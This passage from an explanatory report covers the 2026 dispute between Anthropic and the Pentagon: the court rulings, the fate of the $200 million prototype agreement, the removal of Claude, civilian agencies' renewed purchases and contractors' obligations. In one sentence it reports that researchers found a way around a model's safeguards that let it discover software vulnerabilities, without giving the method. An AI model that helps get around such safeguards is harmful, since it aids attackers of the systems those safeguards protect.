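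The Pentagon can comply with both decisions despite these disagreements. Lin forbade it to enforce the section 3252 designation, the contractor boycott and the rest of the Hegseth Directive. The D.C. Circuit allowed it to enforce the section 4713 designation but did not require it to do anything. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, as long as it leaves those contractors' other business alone. Neither court binds the other, so each set of findings stands until a higher court changes it.

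### The request for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). Full courts rarely agree to this, and do so mainly when a case raises a question of exceptional importance or the decision conflicts with precedent. Anthropic says its case meets both criteria.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. In the petition, Anthropic warns more broadly that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic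 also cites the conflict with Lin's decision, but that ground is probably weaker because she is a trial judge in another circuit and the majority had already explained why her reading of section 3252 did not control its case.

The meaning of "manipulate" looks like Anthropic's best issue, since Henderson has already written an opinion on it and the answer affects every technology supplier. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that the legislative history points to different threats. The history helps Anthropic but may not be decisive, because Congress can have foreign spies in mind and still write a law that covers more than spying, and "any person" is broad.

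Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to overrule its panels in such disputes, but they are less useful for estimating the odds because the court also turns down many requests for full-court review.

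No decision on the petition is known as of early December 2026. It was apparently still pending when Morse wrote, and the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. If the full court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear it. If the full court agrees, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude during the rehearing unless the judges suspend the designation, which the panel declined to do in April.

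## Did the ruling revive the $200 million Pentagon agreement?

Lin's August ruling did not revive the agreement or require the Pentagon to give Anthropic any work. The Pentagon had never promised the company $200 million. It committed about $2 million when it signed the agreement in July 2025. No formal termination is publicly known, but by early October 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude, so the agreement has little practical value even if it is still in force.

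### What the Pentagon agreed to pay

The agreement came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. Anthropic announced it as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling." As Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains, the Pentagon uses such agreements to fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. They are still legally binding.

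According to the Pentagon's award notice, Anthropic was to develop prototypes of advanced AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains," that is, for both combat and the department's ordinary business. The contract database HigherGov reproduces the notice in *HQ08832590014*. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 of its research budget at signing, or 1% of the $200 million ceiling.

A ceiling is the most that the government can spend under an agreement without amending it, but the government does not have to spend that much. To go beyond the first $2 million, the Pentagon would have had to commit more funds to more work, and it could choose not to. Anthropic was therefore not guaranteed the other $198 million.

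It is unclear how much the Pentagon eventually paid. HigherGov's entry dates from August 2025, a month after the award, so it would not show later commitments or a termination. Under fixed-amount agreements like this one, the government usually pays as the company completes agreed pieces of work, so Anthropic may not have received even the first $2 million in full.

However, the agreement was potentially worth more than its budget. If the Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement competitively, as it did here, federal law lets it follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition. When Anthropic lost the Pentagon's interest, it probably also lost its chance at such a contract.

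Google, OpenAI and xAI also received two-year awards of up to $200 million each (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). The Pentagon therefore had agreements with three of Anthropic's main competitors more than seven months before the ban.

### The separate talks about GenAI.mil

The dispute did not start with the July 2025 agreement. Under that agreement, the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon also used Claude through Palantir, under a different arrangement. In fall 2025, while both uses were under way, the two sides began discussing a third, on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

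GenAI.mil offered access to many more users. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used the platform in its first five months, DW reported, citing the department. The demand for "all lawful uses" arose in the talks about the platform.

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. This also put the older agreement at risk, since the Pentagon would presumably have wanted the new clause before committing more money.

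Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. On 15 January, Amodei sent a detailed proposal for the two remaining restrictions. According to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also objected on principle, telling Lin that giving up the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." Better test results might have answered the concern about how the models behave and fail without answering this objection.

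Michael sent his revised draft on 4 March, adding that he was "running out of time." Around then, Amodei was still describing "productive conversations" about whether the Pentagon could keep using Claude and, if not, how to arrange a "smooth transition," according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael then posted on X that the talks were dead, Scientific American reported.

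The deal that collapsed in March was therefore a new one that the two sides had never signed. The $200 million agreement already existed, and what happened to it is harder to establish.

### Did the Pentagon terminate the agreement?

After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon "moved to terminate the contract," according to a summary of Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon ended the contract, because an agency can start the termination process without finishing it.

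But when the government argued against an injunction in the summer, it told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government had an obvious interest in making the harm look small, but it was also in a good position to know. Anthropic's lawyer also knew of no cancellations since March. Neither side's statement, as reported, referred specifically to the July 2025 agreement.

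The Pentagon most likely stopped using the agreement without cancelling it. It had little reason to cancel it, because it could end the work by not adding money. A formal termination would have given Anthropic a specific decision to challenge, and citing Hegseth's post as the reason would have violated the March injunction.

The agreement's end date is uncertain. The award notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, but HigherGov lists an end date of 14 July 2027, which fits the two-year term. The earlier date may have applied only to the work the Pentagon initially funded. If so, that work was due to finish before the ruling, but the full agreement had more than ten months left when Lin ruled.

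### Why the August relief did not restore the work

Lin could vacate the section 3252 designation because it was a decision Hegseth had made and signed. The Pentagon's failure to commit more money under the July 2025 agreement was not such a decision, and Anthropic had not challenged it. Vacating the designation put the company back where it had been in February, with an agreement that entitled it to very little.

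Her order also left the Pentagon free to change vendors, and the section 4713 designation gave it another reason to refuse new work.

Anthropic might have had a case if it could show that the Pentagon was withholding work to carry out the Hegseth Directive, which the injunction forbids. But the Pentagon could answer that Anthropic had refused the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth had required seven weeks before the ban. Lin did not hold that requirement unlawful.

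### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In a memorandum sent on 5 March, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, and told officials to take them off the lists and online marketplaces that the department uses to buy technology.

Lin's March injunction stopped the Pentagon from enforcing that memorandum but still let it change suppliers for lawful reasons, and the removal of Anthropic products continued. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove them all by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which relayed a report by Breaking Defense.

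TechNews described this deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's own, but it is exactly 180 days after the memorandum that Lin had blocked. The laboratory may therefore still have been working to the old timetable. The matching dates do not prove a violation, because the laboratory could have relied on the section 4713 designation instead.

Michael said in a declaration signed in March that the Pentagon was also auditing its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions." Lin noted in August that the government did not claim to have found evidence of wrongdoing. The removal was a precaution against what Anthropic might do, and in part a response to the contract dispute.

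In June, Michael estimated that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete. On 10 September, two weeks after Lin's final ruling, he put it at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a Palantir system for analyzing military intelligence, had moved "months ago," and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. A government lawyer also gave 30 September as the target.

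The August ruling apparently did not slow the removal. The Pentagon had nearly finished by the time of the D.C. Circuit's September decision, so that decision did not cause the removal. It mainly made it harder for Anthropic to return.

On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre published the BBC's Spanish version as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). According to 정's Korean summary of the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into so many systems.

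Some parts of the department may not have stopped using Anthropic's technology. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. It is unclear whether the agency was still using Mythos in October. If it was, the Pentagon would have been making an exception for the newest model from a company it considered a security risk.

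### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. The magazine described this as the contract that Anthropic had just lost. OpenAI did take over Anthropic's role, but probably not its legal agreement. OpenAI had held its own $200 million award since 2025, and nothing suggests that the Pentagon transferred Anthropic's award to it.

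OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for operational flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met strong opposition, including inside the company. If those limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon was less committed to "all lawful uses" than it had claimed. Amodei thought they were less strict, and in an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published, he called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's place, but his criticism suggests one reason the Pentagon may have found OpenAI's terms easier to accept.

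By early June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). DW reported that the Pentagon had also agreed with several AI companies to add their products to GenAI.mil, leaving Anthropic out.

Michael told reporters in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his account is not strong evidence that the replacements are better.

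One anonymous official who spoke to Vincent was less satisfied with the Pentagon's tools. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build AI agents or connect it to email, so a different model might not have helped much.

Michael also gave a reason for the change that was unrelated to Anthropic's views. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company can change from month to month. This is a sensible reason to add suppliers, and Lin's order allows the Pentagon to do so. But it does not explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude entirely, since keeping it would have given the department one more model to choose from. The Pentagon has to rely on the contract dispute or the alleged security risk to explain that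 decision.

### Could Anthropic claim compensation?

Anthropic had not asked Lin for damages, and the APA does not allow them. The constitutional violations she found do not make damages available either. Federal courts have held that neither the First Amendment nor the Due Process Clause by itself entitles a plaintiff to money from the government, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation for speech.

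That leaves a claim for breach of contract. Under the Tucker Act, companies can bring such claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, generally within six years. In arguing that Anthropic did not need a hearing before the ban, the government told Lin that a breach of contract claim was one of the remedies still open to the company.

The claim would be difficult to win, and any award would probably be small. Anthropic would have to identify a promise the Pentagon broke, and choosing not to spend up to the ceiling does not break one. Anthropic would have a much better claim if the Pentagon refused to pay for work it had completed, but perhaps for no more than the $2 million committed at signing. Prototype agreements also usually let the government end the work early and pay only for work already done and some of the company's closing costs.

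Anthropic could cite Lin's finding of retaliation to argue that the Pentagon acted in bad faith. The government would reply that the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation in the section 4713 exclusion. The two sides might also first dispute where the case belongs, because other transaction agreements fall outside many government contracting laws and often set their own procedure for disputes.

Anthropic does not appear to have filed a claim for payment under the July 2025 agreement. Its two known cases, in California and Washington, instead ask judges to review the government's actions.

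## What did the ruling mean for Anthropic's business with civilian agencies?

Anthropic's civilian business had largely recovered before Lin ruled, so the August decision mainly protected it from another cutoff. Civilian agencies had been free to use Claude again since April, and no designation like the Pentagon's prevented this. By late October, GSA had signed a new discount agreement with the company, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had started shutting Claude off in February, was planning to buy it without considering any competitor. Lin's ruling did not require GSA or HHS to take these steps, though it made doing so safer.

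### The $1 agreement

Much of Anthropic's business with civilian agencies rested on a deal that earned it almost nothing. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1. The offer was part of OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide technology deals. The Anthropic deal lasted one year and included technical support and new models as they came out, according to Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025). Use by members of Congress and the judiciary still needed approval, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic offers Claude AI to federal agencies for $1* (2025).

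PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* described Claude's price as $1 per agency, while Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, described it as $1 per user. Either way, the offer would have earned Anthropic little. GSA says its discounted AI tools serve about 3.5 million federal employees, so even $1 for each would have come to only about $3.5 million a year. Presumably the company wanted agencies to come to rely on Claude and keep it when the price rose.

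Agencies also needed assurance that Claude was secure enough for government data. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized it at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. According to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these are the highest certifications for cloud systems that handle unclassified information. Anthropic was also on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* presented this listing as a way to simplify procurement.

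The price, the authorizations and the listing allowed agencies to use or buy Claude but did not require them to.

### What agencies did after the two posts

GSA's suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi did the most damage, because other agencies tried and bought AI through GSA. GSA announced that it "stands with the President," and even agencies with no opinion about the Pentagon dispute lost an easy way to get Claude.

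The evidence in Lin's opinion shows that other agencies acted quickly too, but in different ways:

| Agency | When | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | 27 February | Its director announced on X that it was "terminating all use" |
| State | From 27 February | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
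| HHS | 27 February to 2 March | Said it would disable Claude, then asked staff to look for alternatives |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused to authorize a Claude model, and later announced a general prohibition |
| NASA | Around 28 February | Ended at least some access |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced the end of all use, and removed the models by the end of the week |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Early March | Told staff to take Claude off its website |
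| National Nuclear Security Administration (Energy) | Early March | Paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
| Homeland Security | After the President's post | Ordered firewall blocks for all users |
| Commerce | Early March | Several offices removed Anthropic's products |

Some of these measures went well beyond ending agencies' own use of Claude. The State Department's instruction also covered other companies' contracts in which Anthropic was a subcontractor. The nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work it funded wherever they were using Claude, which could delay projects.

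Poor performance does not explain why agencies removed Claude. Apart from the refusals at the CDC, Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback about Claude from its government customers, and the government did not dispute this.

At least one change seems to have outlasted the ban. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had used Claude in its Elsa chatbot but began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini after Trump's post. This may be the same work for which one of Anthropic's partners switched models, although Lin's opinion does not name the tool. An injunction can quickly restore an agency's access to Claude, but an agency that has rebuilt its software around another model has little reason to switch back.

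### What came back after March

After GSA restored Anthropic's models and Schedule listing in April, new orders followed before the final ruling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) signed delivery orders for Claude in May and July through the reseller Carahsoft, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The FCC placed these orders even though Trump had told every agency to stop using Claude and Lin's injunction did not cover the FCC, which Anthropic had not sued. Two orders from one commission don't show what other agencies outside the lawsuit did, but they suggest that the March ruling had weakened the ban even at agencies the ruling did not bind.

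The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, which the department first bought in 2024. FedScoop published the comment within days of the August ruling, about six months after the department's nuclear security agency stopped work involving Claude.

By August, the agencies that Lin had enjoined had few removals left to reverse, so the ruling mostly made it easier for them to plan. Under the March order, a department considering a long project with Claude had to allow for the government winning the case and the ban returning. After the August ruling, only a higher court could revive the ban.

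Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the decision "removes uncertainty" for companies seeking government business, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Officials' statements soon created more uncertainty. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together," but a day later Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk at the Pentagon. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that such mixed messages might scare off companies afraid of becoming the administration's next target.

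Oxman's view has held up better for civilian agencies. They continued their purchases in the fall, and none appears to have resumed the ban by early December 2026.

### The Treasury as an example

Treasury Secretary Bessent cited "the direction of @POTUS" when he ordered an end to his department's use of Claude. That wording later made the case against the Treasury simple, because it tied the decision directly to Trump's post.

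From 2 April, Lin's preliminary injunction stopped the Treasury from enforcing Bessent's order. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the order was unlawful, vacated it and permanently barred the Treasury from carrying out Trump's post.

If the Treasury wants to drop Claude in 2027, its technology office could compare several models, find that a rival does the same work for less, and move its staff to that one. This would comply with the injunction even if Trump welcomed the result. The Treasury could also let an existing order for Claude run out, or hold an open competition that Anthropic loses.

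Under the ruling, a civilian agency could not use the President's post as grounds for telling staff to stop using Claude. It also could not decide to obey the post and then arrange a comparison to justify that decision. Without internal messages like the ones from the State Department, though, Anthropic would struggle to prove that an agency had done this.

The Treasury Secretary could also try to exclude Anthropic under section 4713, but he would have to follow that statute's procedure. Bessent's announcement of 2 March did not follow it.

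### Government use of Mythos

While the government was defending the ban in court, some of its agencies were seeking access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, on 7 April, five days after the March injunction took effect. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

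On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The talks were "productive and constructive," according to Anthropic's evidence. Lin also cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing protocols for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

The court orders do not fully explain this cooperation. The March injunction stopped NASA from enforcing the ban but did not require it to adopt a new Anthropic model. The budget office belongs to the Executive Office of the President, which Lin had declined to enjoin. The NSA's cooperation is the hardest to reconcile with the government's position, because the agency is part of the Pentagon, where the section 4713 designation was still in force.

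Lin treated the interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic, and the government offered no evidence to explain that interest. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, so an agency might need it for defense even if it distrusted the company. A vendor also has less influence over military operations when its model searches code for flaws than when it runs inside a command system. But these reasons would justify keeping Claude out of certain military systems, not banning it from every agency.

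The government did restrict Mythos in June, but for a different reason. On 12 June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, and Anthropic took both down for all users. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The restrictions ended on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organizations the government had approved.

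Lin's injunction bars the government from carrying out the February posts. The June restrictions arose from concerns about what the models could do, so the injunction does not guarantee that agencies can always use Anthropic's models.

Anthropic continued to expand its government offerings after the August ruling. On 9 September, its new head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said any agency needing FedRAMP High could use Fable 5.1, and the company's Mythos and Opus models would become available "on the high side," which usually means classified systems. She also said the company had worked closely with the White House on its model releases, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

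In October, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that a federal security team using Mythos took about two days to find and fix a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. The company did not name the agency.

### From $1 to paying by use

The $1 offer was due to end on 30 September, but Anthropic extended it by a month. As the new deadline approached, HHS had to decide how to keep a tool it had given its whole workforce in December 2025.

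On 19 October, the department announced plans to give Anthropic a limited contract without competition while it prepared a larger purchase open to several companies. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

The notice shows how much HHS relied on Claude, but it is weak evidence that Claude was the only suitable product. To avoid a competition, an agency has to explain why no other supplier can meet its needs, and many chatbots can draft and summarize. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the justification was questionable and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. The notice announced a plan rather than a signed contract.

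GSA and Anthropic announced their new agreement on 27 October. It gives agencies 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets developers build Claude into their own software. Agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase. State, local, tribal and territorial governments also get the discount. GSA signed the agreement a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, so the Pentagon's victory did not stop the government's main civilian purchasing agency from dealing with Anthropic.

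Anthropic estimated that the government would save $1 billion. If all of the savings come from the 40% discount, purchases would total $2.5 billion at full price and $1.5 billion after the discount. The discounted total would be far more than the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon agreement. But the company did not say how many years the estimate covers, and no agency has promised to spend any of the money.

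The usage figures are encouraging for Anthropic but hard to interpret. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. Weekly active users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, and use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic did not publish the underlying numbers, and the twentyfold comparison starts before HHS gave Claude to its staff. Most of the growth also came while Claude cost federal agencies almost nothing.

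Authorizations are an even less reliable sign of sales. In late October, some Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were still authorized for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, although the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using the company's tools.

Usage-based pricing will show how much agencies are willing to pay for Claude. Analysts cited in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) warned that it also makes bills harder to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. OpenAI switched to similar pricing in September, under a deal that runs through 2028, so agencies have an alternative. If they cut back on Claude in 2027, the reason may be cost, but an agency that wanted to please the President could also use cost as an excuse.

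## What did the ruling change for defense contractors and for Anthropic's revenue?

Since Lin's August ruling, defense contractors have been able to use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon without relying on a temporary court order. The ruling does not extend to Pentagon work, which the section 4713 designation still covers. This distinction matters for Anthropic's revenue because its forecast of billions of dollars in losses depended on how many customers would stop using Claude altogether.

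### From 27 February: the boycott and the designations

Suppose a software firm uses Claude in three ways. It sells the Pentagon a personnel program in which Claude answers employees' questions. It uses Claude to sort public comments for the Treasury under a separate contract, and its own staff use Claude to write emails and marketing copy.

Taken literally, the Hegseth Directive made this firm choose between using Claude and doing business with the Pentagon. The boycott covered all three uses and took effect immediately. The Treasury was also removing Claude because of the President's post, which created a second problem for the Treasury contract.

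Lawyers quickly doubted that the boycott was legal, but they did not tell clients to ignore it. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) explained that Hegseth's claim went beyond section 3252. Still, the firm could not rule out that the Pentagon would threaten companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the government.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told Anthropic's customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. He read it as applying only to Claude used "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War."

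The two designations apply differently to the firm's three uses. Section 3252 covers national security systems, which generally do not include routine personnel software. The Pentagon's regulations under that statute also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract," such as software for ordinary office use. Section 4713 covers information technology more generally, including the personnel program. It does not cover the Treasury contract, because Hegseth could exclude Anthropic only from his own department's purchases.

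The firm would probably have learned its duties from a customer. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, warned on 10 March that contractors might receive instructions from the government or the main contractors above them, and advised them to check their contracts for supply chain risk clauses. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer had already told officials to write the ban into every contract with military suppliers.

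Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models. The firm would have this problem if Claude had also helped write the personnel program. The firm could remove the chatbot fairly easily, but it might not know which parts of the code Claude had written.

### From 2 April: the March injunction

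Once the March injunction took effect, the firm could use Claude in its office again, and for the Treasury if the Treasury agreed. The injunction did not help with the personnel program. A&O Shearman pointed out that contractors still had "certain affirmative compliance obligations" under section 4713.

Law firms described those obligations differently. Kilpatrick Townsend treated the Pentagon's action as an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the 2018 law that contains section 4713. The government had issued only one such order before, in September 2025, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis. But Wiley wrote in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic under that act.

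A standard clause in federal contracts requires contractors to check a government website for exclusion orders and report any banned products they find. If Wiley is right, the software firm had no such duty regarding Claude, and its obligations came from its own Pentagon contract or from an instruction to remove Claude.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. For this firm, that decision conflicted less with Lin's injunction than it appeared to, because the injunction had freed the firm's civilian and office use of Claude, while the D.C. Circuit had left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of the personnel program. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* noted a "tension" between the two rulings, and a press report reproduced in longform.social's *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain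 risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described "conflicting legal signals" for contractors.

Contractors still had reasons to be careful. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* advised "measured caution" because the government could appeal. In an analysis published by Chambers, the law firm Fluet said officials would need to explain what happened to contract changes and certifications that companies had made because of the ban. A contractor that had promised in March not to use Claude anywhere could not be sure in April that the promise had lapsed.

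In June, while the injunction was in force, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). The post did not revive the boycott, but a contractor hoping for more Pentagon work might have seen it as a reason to avoid Claude.

### From 27 August: the final ruling

Lin's final ruling did not immediately change what the firm could do with Claude, but it made the firm less likely to have to rebuild its Treasury work around another model on short notice.

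Vacatur is particularly useful to contractors because they were not plaintiffs. If the Pentagon violates the injunction, Anthropic is the obvious party to complain to Lin, and a contractor would probably have to persuade Anthropic to do so. But a contractor benefits from vacatur without anyone's help, because an order that Lin has cancelled cannot bind it.

Neither remedy fully protects the firm from quiet retaliation. If a Pentagon official chose another bidder because the firm still used Claude in its office, the firm would probably never learn the real reason.

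The ruling also left the personnel program where it was, since the Pentagon could still tell the firm to exclude Claude under section 4713.

### From 25 September: the D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit's decision did not change the legal status of any of the three uses, because the section 4713 designation had been in force since March. But it made Claude much less likely to return soon to the Pentagon personnel program, because that would mean putting Claude into the Pentagon's information systems. The majority found that doing so was a risk whether "the Department or its contractors" did it, according to Bot Mutiny.

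It is less clear whether the firm may use Claude to write the program's code. The government told Lin that a contractor could do this under a general license for Claude Code, but that concession was about section 3252. Section 4713 defines the technology it covers more broadly, including products with "embedded or incidental" information technology. The firm could reasonably argue that code written by Claude does not necessarily have Claude embedded in it, but it would be safer to ask the Pentagon first.

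The broader definition can also affect office use because it covers processing controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government data that is not classified, on a contractor's own systems. An employee may use Claude to draft an advertisement, but pasting protected Pentagon personnel records into it could bring that use under section 4713.

The table shows the firm's position after each change. The last row assumes that its staff do not give Claude any protected Pentagon data.

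| Use of Claude | From 27 February | From 2 April | From 27 August | From 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Inside the Pentagon program** | The boycott forbade it; from 4 March, section 4713 also let the Pentagon exclude it | The Pentagon could still exclude it | No change | No change, but an appeals court has upheld the exclusion |
| **Writing code for that program** | The boycott forbade it | Uncertain under section 4713 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
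| **In the Treasury contract** | The boycott forbade it, and the Treasury was dropping Claude | Allowed for the time being if the Treasury agreed | Allowed, with no end date, if the Treasury agrees | No change |
| **In the firm's own office** | The boycott forbade it, though no statute supported the boycott | Allowed for the time being | Allowed, with no end date | No change |

### What lawyers and trade groups have advised since September

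After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Neither court requires contractors to stop, and a company that did would be doing voluntarily what Hegseth's boycott demanded.

Dropping Claude entirely might still make sense for some companies. Keeping it out of Pentagon work while using it elsewhere requires separate systems, staff training and checks on subcontractors. A company that earns nearly all its money from the Pentagon and uses Claude for little more than email may find it cheaper to switch. The firm in the example would lose more by switching, because it would have to rebuild its Treasury work to avoid a ban that Lin had cancelled.

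The trade association CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a law against foreign cyber espionage into a way for the government to pressure its suppliers, because a restriction that a supplier openly places on its product can now count as a supply chain risk. For example, if the software firm built its personnel program so that managers could not use it to monitor employees' private messages, and the Pentagon wanted that function, it might treat the firm itself as a risk even if the firm had dropped Claude. CCIA represents technology vendors, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the statute, but its concern follows from the majority's definition of a supply chain risk.

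In March, Fluet thought Lin's reasoning might give companies a retaliation claim if the government punished them for public criticism. But after the September decision, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors might be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

The more recent warning is probably the better guide for a company that fears a section 4713 designation, because only the D.C. Circuit can review those designations and it found no retaliation against Anthropic. Lin's ruling is more useful to a contractor that faces some other punishment and can sue in a district court.

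### How much did Anthropic expect to lose?

In a March court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse," according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. For Pentagon work alone, Rao put the revenue at risk at hundreds of millions of dollars.

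The two figures differ largely because of how customers might interpret the ban. Rao adjusted the larger estimate for the chance that a customer would take "a maximal reading," meaning it would cut ties with Anthropic even where the designation did not require it. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might drop Claude from its civilian business to protect its military contracts.

This also explains how Amodei could tell customers that the vast majority were unaffected while Rao was warning of billions in losses. Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao was predicting how frightened customers would react. Both also had reasons to emphasize their side, since Anthropic wanted to keep its customers and to convince a judge that it needed emergency relief.

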